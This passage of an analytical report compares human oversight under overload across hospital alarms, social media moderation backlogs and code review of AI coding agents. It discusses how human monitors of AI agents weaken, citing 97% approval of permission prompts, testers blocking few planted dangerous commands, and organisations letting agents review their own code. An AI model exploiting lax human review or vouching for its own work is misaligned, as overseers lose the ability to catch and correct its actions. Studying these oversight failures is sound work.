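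None of the hospital studies reports that staff became too strict because overload had made them miss things. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that nurses who had just rescued a patient would answer that patient's later alarms faster, but had too few such cases to check. Answering faster would be a reaction to a real emergency, and probably a sensible one.

### Interrupted workers and full-time readers

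The clinicians and the radiologists probably differ so much because their jobs differ. Reading mammograms was the radiologists' task for the session. They set their own pace, chose their breaks and knew that a second expert would read the same images. Reminders interrupted the clinicians during other work, often just as they opened a patient's record. An engineer who gets a permission prompt while thinking about a bug is in a similar position to the clinicians. Someone who spends a morning auditing a sample of agents' logs is more like the radiologists, and the English results give some reason to expect that person to stay accurate for an hour or two.

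Radiologists in Britain's breast screening programme read at least 5,000 cases a year, and the programme eventually learns about many of the cancers they miss, because the women develop symptoms. Few companies could tell an auditor of AI agents' logs which harmful actions the auditor missed last year. Without that feedback, auditors may not become as skilled as the radiologists, however carefully they read.

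Override rates in medicine apply least well to the oversight of AI agents. A doctor who dismisses a drug warning usually knows something about the patient that isn't in the software, so many overrides are correct. When a user approves an agent's command, the agent often has more information about what the command does than the user has. A 90% override rate could therefore reflect good clinical judgment, while users who approve nearly every command may just be trusting the agent.

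## Backlogs and wrongful removals in content moderation

Social media companies have used human reviewers alongside high-volume software for years, and they publish some of the results. As in the oversight of AI agents, the software handles most items alone and passes some to a person, and there are far more items than people could read. The Oversight Board is a body that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created to review its moderation decisions. The board's 2022 opinion, *Meta's cross-check program*, reports that Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day. Even at 99% accuracy, that would be a million mistakes a day.

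The companies' records also cover something the hospital studies did not, a sudden loss of review capacity.

### From automated score to appeal

Moderation usually starts with a classifier that scores how likely each post or video is to break a rule. Software removes items that score above a high threshold, leaves low-scoring ones alone and sends many of those in between to a queue for human reviewers. Users can add to the queue by reporting posts. Software also removes copies of material that reviewers have already judged to break the rules. Users can appeal a removal. At YouTube, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, the appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. Many removals bring a strike, a mark against the account that can lead to suspension.

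Suppose 1,000 posts a day score in the middle range and 400 of them break the rules. With enough reviewers, people check them all. If half the reviewers leave, 500 posts a day go unread. If the company removes those automatically, it takes down about 300 acceptable posts. If it leaves them up, about 200 that break the rules stay online. Either way, the queue stays short. If the company still requires a person to read every post, the queue grows by 500 a day, and the company must also decide whether posts stay visible while they wait.

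### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic took part of YouTube's 10,000-person moderation team offline, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options. It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let software remove more videos without human review, even though some would be harmless.

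YouTube let the software remove more videos and accepted the lowest accuracy in the areas it considered most sensitive. Removals for suspected violent extremism or possible harm to children more than tripled. They included dares, challenges and other videos that people had posted innocently.

The table's figures for the first half of 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The figures for the end of 2019 come from an earlier Tubefilter article (2020), and those for a later quarter come from Google.

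| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | A later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Share of removals appealed | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Videos reinstated | about 25,000 | about 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

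The 2019 column is the least reliable. YouTube later found that it had counted appeals against other penalties, such as age restrictions, and had recorded some videos as reinstated when they were not.

Appeals roughly doubled in the second quarter of 2020, mainly because removals nearly doubled. The share of removals that people appealed barely changed. The success rate of appeals is much better evidence of lower accuracy than their number. If the usual 166,000 appeals succeeded at the first quarter's rate, about three quarters of the additional 159,000 must have succeeded.

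The number of videos YouTube removed wrongly is harder to estimate. The 161,000 it reinstated include only those whose owners appealed and won. Applying the 50% success rate of appeals to all removals would give 5.7 million, but that is probably too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. YouTube also did not issue strikes for most videos removed without human review, which spared innocent users a penalty but gave them less reason to appeal.

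YouTube's account suggests that the true number of wrongful removals was far above 161,000. In a normal quarter, its reviewers let millions of software-flagged videos stay up. If YouTube had removed even 25% of four million such videos without human review, it would have made a million wrongful removals, about six times as many as it reinstated.

On these figures, there were far too few extra appeals to refill the queue and keep the overload going. They amounted to about 1,750 a day for a company with thousands of moderators. Fewer than 3% of removals came back for review this way, compared with half of all reviewed items in the earlier example of self-sustaining overload. The count leaves out people who uploaded the same video again, but only a very large number of them would change the conclusion.

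By September 2020 YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Tubefilter (2020) reported that month that its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, described the reliance on less precise machines as a decision made at the beginning of the pandemic. The heavy over-removal eventually ended, or at least the success rate of appeals fell well below its pre-pandemic level, and YouTube reinstated only 26,483 videos in July to September 2023. But these figures can't show whether accuracy recovered within weeks of the reviewers' return or took a year, which is the interval that the theory of windup concerns.

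### Facebook's missing removals and missing appeals

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020. Rosen (2020), the company's vice president of integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that with fewer reviewers, Facebook and Instagram had acted on less content about suicide and self-injury, and Instagram had also acted on less child nudity and sexual exploitation. Facebook relied heavily on people in these areas to judge posts and to help improve the software that finds copies. Rosen said reviewers still prioritized the most harmful material.

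Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. The shortage of reviewers can't explain the whole drop, because they went home only in March. Even if Facebook had acted on nothing that month, the first quarter's total should have fallen by about a third, but it fell by two thirds. The 46% fall from the first quarter to the second is better evidence of the shortage's effect, although people may also have posted different things during lockdown.

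Over the same period, removals of hate speech rose sharply. Facebook acted on 9.6 million pieces in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second, and Instagram's total went from 808,900 to 3.3 million. Rosen attributes the increases to better detection software in English and to its expansion into other languages, including Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese.

Facebook's removals rose where software could do the work and fell where they depended on people, so it is a little too simple to say that YouTube removed too much and Facebook too little. Some of Facebook's additional hate speech removals may also have been mistakes, as at YouTube. Nobody outside the company can tell, because Facebook often couldn't offer appeals that quarter, so the low number of appeals can't be used to judge accuracy. Users could still register disagreement, and Facebook reviewed many of those cases and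 restored posts where it thought it had been wrong.

Facebook also lost some of its estimates of prevalence, the share of all views that are views of rule-breaking content, which indicates how much its moderation misses. In the second quarter it could not calculate prevalence for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity, because it had put removing harmful content ahead of measuring it. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives only a ceiling of 0.05% of views, so prevalence could have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% without exceeding it.

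Facebook moved people from measuring errors to correcting them, whereas a thermostat keeps measuring the temperature even when the heating is at full power. The choice was probably sensible in an emergency, but the company probably missed more errors in those months than at other times, and its record of them is the least complete for that period.

In the third quarter, the number of suicide and self-injury posts that Instagram acted on rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million, and the number involving child nudity or sexual exploitation roughly doubled from 481,000 to 1.0 million, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). These increases came just after a shortage of reviewers, but they don't show overcorrection, because removal totals don't measure how many acceptable posts were removed. Facebook's review capacity was still below normal, and Rosen describes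 some measures as returning to their pre-pandemic levels. Reviewers may also have been catching up on posts that had gone unread in the spring.

The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook later fell, from 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.07–0.08% in the fourth, and that of violent and graphic content fell from 0.07% to 0.05% (Rosen, 2021, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*). Facebook had not published a prevalence figure for hate speech before the third quarter, so there is no way to check whether users saw more of it in the spring.

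### Meta's lower thresholds in October 2023

In 2020 capacity fell while the load stayed roughly normal, but in October 2023 the load rose. Users posted an exceptional amount of violent and graphic material after the Hamas attacks of 7 October and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza. Meta responded by lowering the score at which its software removes posts automatically. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language, and according to the Oversight Board it covered rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying.

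Where human review was limited, lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts but more likely to remove acceptable ones. Like YouTube in 2020, Meta reduced the damage by withholding some strikes. It did not issue them for posts that its software had removed as copies of known videos.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video that an Instagram user posted in the second week of November. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated high confidence that it broke the rules. Meta restored it with a warning screen only after the Board had selected the case.

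Rejecting appeals automatically saves reviewers' time but defeats most of the purpose of an appeal. If a classifier mistakes a news video for gore, a similar classifier will probably make the same mistake on appeal. The company then records the removal as upheld, which looks like evidence that it was right. YouTube could at least see the problem in its alarming 50% success rate for appeals, but automatic rejections can hide wrongful removals.

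In the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision, the main problem was delay. Meta at first removed all videos showing the moment of a hostage's abduction, whatever the purpose of the post. Families were soon sharing them to raise awareness, so around 20 October Meta began to allow them with a warning screen, but only from accounts on a special list that guarantees extra human review. It was unsure whether it had enough reviewers to apply the exception more widely. On 16 November, nearly four weeks later, it decided that it did and extended the exception to everyone. The extension covered only videos posted after that date, so earlier removals stood unless somebody reopened them.

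The Board thought Meta should have acted sooner. It accepted the strict rule for the first days, but would have accepted the exception for everyone before 16 November.

As of 11 December, more than two months after the attacks, Meta had not returned its removal thresholds to their earlier levels. This is the closest example in the moderation records of strict removal continuing after a reviewer shortage, because by then Meta had found enough reviewers for the hostage exception. The Board also noted that Gaza in November did not pose the same problems as 7 October, when attackers were broadcasting their own atrocities.

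But having enough reviewers for one exception doesn't mean Meta had enough for everything the lower thresholds covered. The disturbance also hadn't ended, since the war was still going on and people were still posting graphic footage. Meta may have left the thresholds low out of caution, because it still lacked reviewers, or because nobody had set a date for raising them. Meta said the change was temporary, but that doesn't help determine which of these reasons is correct.

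### Two queues for the same reviewers

The special list belongs to cross-check, a Meta programme that aims to prevent wrongful removals by giving some posts a second human review before the company acts on them. Some of the same teams work through two queues, which the full version of the Oversight Board's 2022 opinion describes in unusual detail.

The first queue is for posts from listed accounts, including politicians, news organisations, celebrities and large advertisers. Meta guarantees these posts further review, and they stay visible until that review is finished. Meta's internal target for the first stage was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days.

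The overall average was probably well above five days. The United States and Canada produced 42% of the posts reviewed this way. If the United States alone produced 40%, its 12-day waits would contribute 4.8 days to the average before counting other countries. The figures may not cover exactly the same period, however.

Meta told the Board that it had never intended to have a constant backlog, and that the waiting posts were probably of low severity. But Meta also blamed a backlog when a serious post stayed up for more than a day. In that post, a Brazilian football star shared a video with intimate images of another person without their consent, and it drew 56 million views.

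Posts from everyone else can enter the second queue if an algorithm flags a removal that may be mistaken or have serious consequences. These posts also stay up at first, but reviewers handle posts from listed accounts before them. If a post isn't reviewed within two to four days, it times out and Meta carries out the original decision.

Reviewers found that about 80% of the posts they reached in the second queue broke no rule in early 2022, and about 70% between March and May. If the posts that timed out were similar, Meta wrongly acted against about 700 of every 1,000 of them. The real figure may be lower, since reviewers are likely to take the most doubtful removals first, but half that rate would still be 350 of every 1,000.

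The same shortage of reviewers led Meta to leave up too many posts from listed accounts and take down too many from everyone else. Which mistake it made depended on what it had decided should happen to a post that nobody reviewed, so stored error isn't needed to explain either one. Similarly, if an AI agent's request expires without an answer, the direction of any mistake would depend on whether the software treats the request as approved or refused.

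Meta reported clearing the backlog for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of the cases opened between January and June 2023, resolution took 96% less time than in the previous six months. A cut of that size would reduce a 12-day wait to about half a day. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which could easily include very long waits.

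The effect on accuracy is unknown. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were correct. It relied on the overturn rate, the share of reviewed posts that it decided to leave up, which ranged from 30% to 90% over the year for listed accounts. A high rate could mean that many of the reviewed posts were acceptable or that reviewers were lenient with important users.

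### Measuring a backlog from European reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish moderation reports every six months. The reports must cover the number of moderators, their languages, the use and estimated error rate of automation, the median time taken to act on notices and complaints, and the number of decisions the platform reversed after a complaint. Companies have had to collect the data in a common format since July 2025. The required reports cover much more than Facebook or YouTube published about the spring of 2020.

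It still falls short of a backlog. Queueing theory offers a simple way to estimate one, known as Little's law:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average number that arrive per day, and W is the average number of days each one stays. If 10,000 complaints arrive a day and each takes two days on average, about 20,000 are open at any moment.

The formula uses the mean time to settle a complaint, but the reports give the median. Suppose a platform settles 60% of complaints within an hour and takes 30 days to settle the rest. The median is under an hour, but the mean is about 12 days and around 120,000 complaints are open. The worst delays on the children's ward didn't show up in the median either. A platform could fix this by publishing the mean as well, or better, the number of open complaints and the age of the oldest.

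Six-month figures can also obscure short overloads. A two-week surge makes up about 8% of the reporting period, so a platform could become severely overloaded and recover without the figures changing much. Staff totals don't reveal these overloads either, because they don't show how many hours moderators spent on each queue, or when.

Platforms must also send an explanation of each removal, and of many other restrictions, to a public database. The records carry dates, so a researcher can work out how old a post was when the platform acted. That age includes the time before anybody noticed the post, which may be most of it. Posts that a platform left up or has not yet reviewed don't appear in the database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the entries, describes them as self-reported.

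Software first found 95% of the videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), but a person may have made the final decision on many of them. The European rules require separate reporting of automated detection and automated decisions, and only the share of automated decisions shows how much work has moved from reviewers to software.

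Reversal counts have the same weakness as YouTube's reinstatement counts, since they include only people who complained. They can also contain errors. YouTube cut its published number of reinstated videos for July to September 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 after finding bugs in its reporting system. Counting methods change too. In April to June 2025, YouTube began counting each terminated channel once, even if the channel had broken several rules. A 15% change in a quarter's reversals could therefore be a reporting error, so evidence of overcorrection would have to be a larger change.

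### Whether strictness outlasted the shortage

The theory of windup predicts that pressure for strictness builds up during saturation, and that strictness then persists longer the longer the overload lasted.

YouTube's account fits the first prediction badly. The company expected to miss harmful videos, so it widened automatic removal at the outset rather than tightening its settings step by step after a long run of errors. Quarterly totals couldn't have shown such steps, but a decision made in advance wouldn't have involved them. Meta also described its change as a response to the surge of posts, but it didn't give dates for each threshold, so it may have lowered some of them later, after seeing what it had missed.

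The over-removal during the shortage doesn't count as windup either. YouTube used automatic removal in place of review that its staff couldn't do, like the second valve in the heating example, and could stop using it the day its reviewers came back.

The second prediction is that YouTube would stop then, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it did. Weekly appeal success rates for autumn 2020, alongside the number of reviewers working each week, would help a lot. The third-quarter Facebook figures come from a period when Facebook was still short of reviewers, and Meta's thresholds were still low in December 2023, during a war. The cross-check backlog did clear, but without a measure of accuracy, nobody can tell whether reviewers became stricter.

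Testing the third prediction requires several overloads of different lengths, each with a known start and end. The moderation records include a shortage that lasted some months in 2020, a surge with no clear end by December 2023, and a cross-check backlog that seems to have lasted more than a year. Their causes differed, as did the companies' defaults. The cross-check backlog was probably the longest of the three, and it made Meta more lenient toward listed accounts for as long as it lasted.

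A platform could test for overcorrection using its own records. It would need the date of every threshold change, reviewers' weekly hours, and a random sample of removals from before, during and after the shortage. Experienced reviewers would judge the sampled removals again without knowing when each took place. If the share of wrongful removals stayed high after reviewers' hours had recovered and the flow of harmful posts had fallen, that would be overcorrection. The platform would need the dates of the threshold changes to tell whether error had built up or someone had just forgotten to change the settings back.

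## Code review under agent load in company records and developer surveys

Software companies' tools record much of what the moderation reports leave out. They log when an engineer submits a pull request, when a reviewer responds, how many comments follow and whether the reviewer sends the change back. Researchers can see whether reviewers slow down, approve more changes or become stricter after a company adopts agents, although the logs don't show how closely anyone read the code.

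### Review times and finished work at 700 firms

Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), obtained such records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, they analysed about 300 million events recorded at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a program in which teams list tasks, called issues, and mark them as resolved.

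The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences design that compares the change at firms that have just adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that haven't adopted one. If pull requests per engineer go from 10 to 14 a month at the adopters and from 10 to 11 at the others, the estimated effect is three more pull requests per engineer per month.

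The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and pilots, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That's plausible, but a firm that buys agents may also be pressing its engineers to produce more in other ways, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of that pressure.

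AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer works, had small effects. Lines of code rose 12%, commits (saved changes to code) 9% and pull requests 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23%, all statistically significant increases. These firm-wide averages include engineers who never used an agent. If only half of a firm's engineers used one, a 30% average increase would mean that those engineers wrote about 60% more code.

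The firms did not finish significantly more work. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average, so the count does not appear to hide a shift to bigger issues.

Reviewers seem to have pushed back on much of the extra code. Review times rose 49%, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the paper. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back nearly doubled from 13%, and reviewers left more comments. The firms apparently handled the extra review work without many more people, since Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers alone they could rule out only a fall of more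 than 13.8%.

### What five more months of data changed

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026. The new sample covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream (*Produktivität mit KI*, 2026). The other November figures below come from Woodruff's newsletter article on the revision, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

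| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |

Agents improved during the added months, which may explain part of the increase. But the number of firms also fell, so the two columns shouldn't be read as a single trend. The most important change is in finished work, where the new estimate of 13.7% is above the August version's plausible range but still less than a third of the increase in lines of code.

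Pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review then takes 58.5% longer. (The total delay rises by slightly less than either figure, presumably because Chen and Stratton estimated each one separately.) Reviewers leave 38.6% more comments per change. People still do most of the reviewing, although 79.1% of the firms have adopted AI review tools.

Two days before writing about the revision, Woodruff published an essay claiming that most teams under this pressure rubber-stamp code. Woodruff retracted that claim because of the new figures and now thinks the typical firm "responds by reading harder".

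Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell 22.7% and labour spent on review rose 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose 35.7%, so review labour per pull request rose about 6%. Each pull request also contains about 6% more lines, so review labour per line has hardly changed. If the estimates can be compared this way, much of the additional review time is probably spent waiting, including waiting for the author between rounds.

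Reviewers who keep up their effort are still far from rubber-stamping. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly either, although Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

These delays don't show that reviewers have reached saturation, because delays can rise sharply before then. In the simple queueing model, if a reviewer can check 10 items an hour, an increase in arrivals from 8 to 8.75 an hour (9%) lengthens the delay from 30 to 48 minutes (60%). An average effect also can't show whether delays are still growing, as they would be at saturation.

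Some teams may be saturated even if the typical firm is not. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, so a firm can't simply lend a busy team reviewers from a quiet one. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that a single senior colleague had to approve every change on their project and reviewed the junior's work about once a week. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reports the interview.

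In the revised paper, Chen and Stratton's model also projects that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Five-year projections like these could easily be wrong, but Woodruff is probably right that executives will read the gap as a reason to speed up review. Approval times would fall whether they did this by making changes easier to understand or by approving more of them unread.

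### From code written to software released

A second group of economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), followed individual developers instead of firms. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines public activity on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, and covers more than 100,000 developers.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a developer from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. This avoids comparing adopters with current non-users, many of whom may be using AI privately. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

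The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows estimated activity for developers who have adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
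| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Earlier tools show the same pattern. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they estimate at 0.25. In a simplified version with equal weights, X for the incoming work and H for human effort, output is:

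Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ = −3

When incoming code (X), human effort (H) and output (Y) all start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises output by only 26%, because the same people still have to deal with it. Doubling both the code and the human effort would double output.

Human effort includes more than review, however, and most of the shrinkage in the table happens before anyone could review the code. The multiple falls by a factor of almost seven between lines written and pull requests submitted, from 17.3 to 2.5. It falls by a factor of about two between pull requests and releases, and some of that drop must reflect developers' decisions about when to publish a new version. Line counts are also easy to inflate, since an agent can produce thousands of lines that its user throws away or never submits. A release may contain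 more improvements than it used to and still count as one.

The study is therefore evidence of a bottleneck somewhere in human work, but it gives little indication of how much of that bottleneck is review. Its data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use, which Jellyfish's records are more likely to include.

Demand may also be a limit. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. If the additional apps are poor or nobody can find them, faster review would not help much.

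### How reviewers choose which agent work to read

Reviewers can also cope with too many pull requests by not reading some of them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they decide whether a pull request written largely by AI deserves their time. Few treated AI authorship as a reason to reject it outright. Respondents wanted a change of limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, an author who answered questions and someone to maintain the code once it was in use. When these were missing, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change.

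The survey relies on people's own accounts of what they do, but Rahman and colleagues summarise several studies of actual behaviour in public code repositories. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. When there was a review, automated agents often did a substantial part of it, and the people involved were often steering the agent rather than checking its work independently.

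Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. That figure covers only the changes that somebody chose to discuss. If reviewers ignore hopeless pull requests, the average number of rounds understates the work needed to review everything agents submit.

The comparison may also reflect which repositories agents work in. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) argues that any comparison of agents' results across repositories must account for the repository itself. A project with demanding maintainers will have more rounds of review whoever writes the code, and an 11.8% difference is small enough for the mix of projects to matter.

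Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found signs that the pressure on reviewers affects outsiders. They estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Maintainers may have become stricter with these contributors, or the contributions may have gotten worse. Reviewers at a company have less freedom to ignore submissions, since these come from colleagues.

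### What reviewers at one large company report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of others at a large, unnamed multinational software company. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the study as an intern there. The researchers chose most of the interviewees for reviewing unusually many pull requests.

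The survey was emailed to 28,130 people in July and August 2026, and the analysis used 2,590 responses, a rate of 9%. Only 6% finished the questionnaire. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so most comparisons with the time before AI use responses from about 240 to 320 people.

The survey's response rate was only 9%, so its results could be heavily biased. Of those who responded, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. If only 40% of all developers found it harder but they were twice as likely to answer as the others, they would make up 57% of the responses. Overloaded developers might instead have been too busy to reply, which would bias the result the other way.

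| Experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

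More than half of respondents said review left them more mentally drained than before and that they had less patience for it. One interviewee said "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". But there was no clear rise in pull requests being merged without review by someone who had wanted to review them.

The complaint about size seems inconsistent with the Jellyfish records, where the average pull request grew by only about 6%. The company may differ from the firms in those records, but an average can also hide a few very large changes. If pull requests used to average 100 lines, and one in 100 now has 700 while the rest still average 100, the average rises by only 6%. A busy reviewer will still see one of the 700-line pull requests every few weeks and remember it.

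Shallower reading can be a sensible use of scarce attention if software reliably catches small details. Respondents agreed, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews had shifted away from such details and towards design and purpose. But several interviewees said that volume had forced this shift on them, and reviewers who read this way may miss a subtly wrong line of code.

Newman and colleagues tried four measures of how much people used or encountered AI in review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. The researchers suspect that heavy workloads lead people to use AI, rather than the reverse. One interviewee, for example, had built a review agent after seeing how much time reviews could take.

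Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. These answers are compatible with the first result, because a reviewer who works 25% faster but receives 50% more changes will still fall further behind. The survey doesn't show how those reviewers would manage without AI, because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a mid-sized company after management ordered engineers to double their output with AI. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, the review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. An average across hundreds of firms can easily hide a change like this at one company.

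In a smaller industry survey by the publisher LeadDev, 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders also called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

### Stricter reviewers and permissive prompt users

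Reviewers now send back about a quarter of pull requests, while Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Both groups are mostly programmers overseeing coding agents, so why do they behave so differently?

Part of the gap exists because a prompt usually concerns a single command, whereas a pull request may combine dozens of decisions, any of which can be a reason to send it back. If a reviewer accepted each part of a change 97% of the time and a typical change had nine parts, the reviewer would send back 24% of the changes. Comparing approval rates for prompts and pull requests therefore can't show which group of reviewers is more careful. But the difference in size doesn't explain why Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of the plainly dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

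Poorer drafts are a good explanation for why code reviewers now ask for more changes. The share of pull requests sent back doubled while the average pull request hardly grew, so size alone probably didn't cause the increase. Newman and colleagues' respondents also reported more code that was subtly wrong and more authors who couldn't explain it. But more of them said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common, and they saw no clear change in how well authors tested their code or followed conventions.

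If pull requests have become worse, reviewers could send back more of them while paying less attention. Suppose 16% of pull requests once needed changes and reviewers caught 80% of those. They would have sent back 13% of all pull requests and let 3% through with faults. If half now need changes and reviewers catch only half of those, they send back 25% and let 25% through with faults. The steady number of bug reports makes such a steep decline in attention unlikely, but a milder one would fit both the Jellyfish records and the many developers who say their reviews are less thorough than they would like. Comparing the share of planted faults that reviewers caught before and after agents arrived would show whether attention had declined.

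Stricter rules adopted after outages could also have lengthened reviews. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated changes had caused outages. Such a rule would make people wait for senior engineers, but it would increase the share of changes sent back only if those engineers had higher standards. One company can't explain an average across hundreds of firms. The number of bug reports stayed flat, which gives no sign of a widespread rise in failures, though it doesn't include outages. Dated records of new rules would help test this explanation. If it is right, strictness should rise in steps after incidents rather than as companies adopt agents.

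Accountability seems a more likely reason for the difference between the two groups. A reviewer's name stays on a merged change, and since most reviewers know that part of the code, they may well have to fix it later. The practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey also wanted to know who would own the code after the merge. Someone answering a permission prompt is usually supervising their own agent and wants it to finish, and no colleague will ask why they clicked yes. They do risk their own files, but this has not made most of them cautious. None of these studies varied accountability, so this explanation rests mainly on plausibility.

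A code reviewer can also put off a decision. In the company survey, 41% said they had started looking briefly at a pull request before deciding whether to read it closely, wait for the author or skip it. When an agent stops for permission, its user can't delay much without losing the benefit of having an agent. The longer waits in the Jellyfish data fit this account, because reviewers let the queue grow when they could have cleared it by approving everything.

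But the option to wait can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans their agents propose, even though an agent waiting for plan approval is just as idle as one waiting to run a command. People may reject plans more often because they come up far less often than commands and are easy to change before work starts. That suggests the difference depends at least partly on what people have to judge, not only on how long they have.

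A company could separate some of these causes by sending a random share of permission prompts to a colleague who shares responsibility for the result, and collecting others in a list for the user to answer an hour later. If the colleagues refused many more dangerous commands than the users did, the likely reason would be accountability or distance from the work. If the delayed prompts produced the same improvement, time would matter more.

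Some evidence suggests that code reviewers, like prompt users, can become less careful. It comes from the company where AI took over most review and from a paper by Yu and colleagues (2026), which Newman and colleagues cite, subtitled *Rising Approval and Declining Scrutiny in Human Review of AI Agent Code*.

### Whether revisions refill the queue

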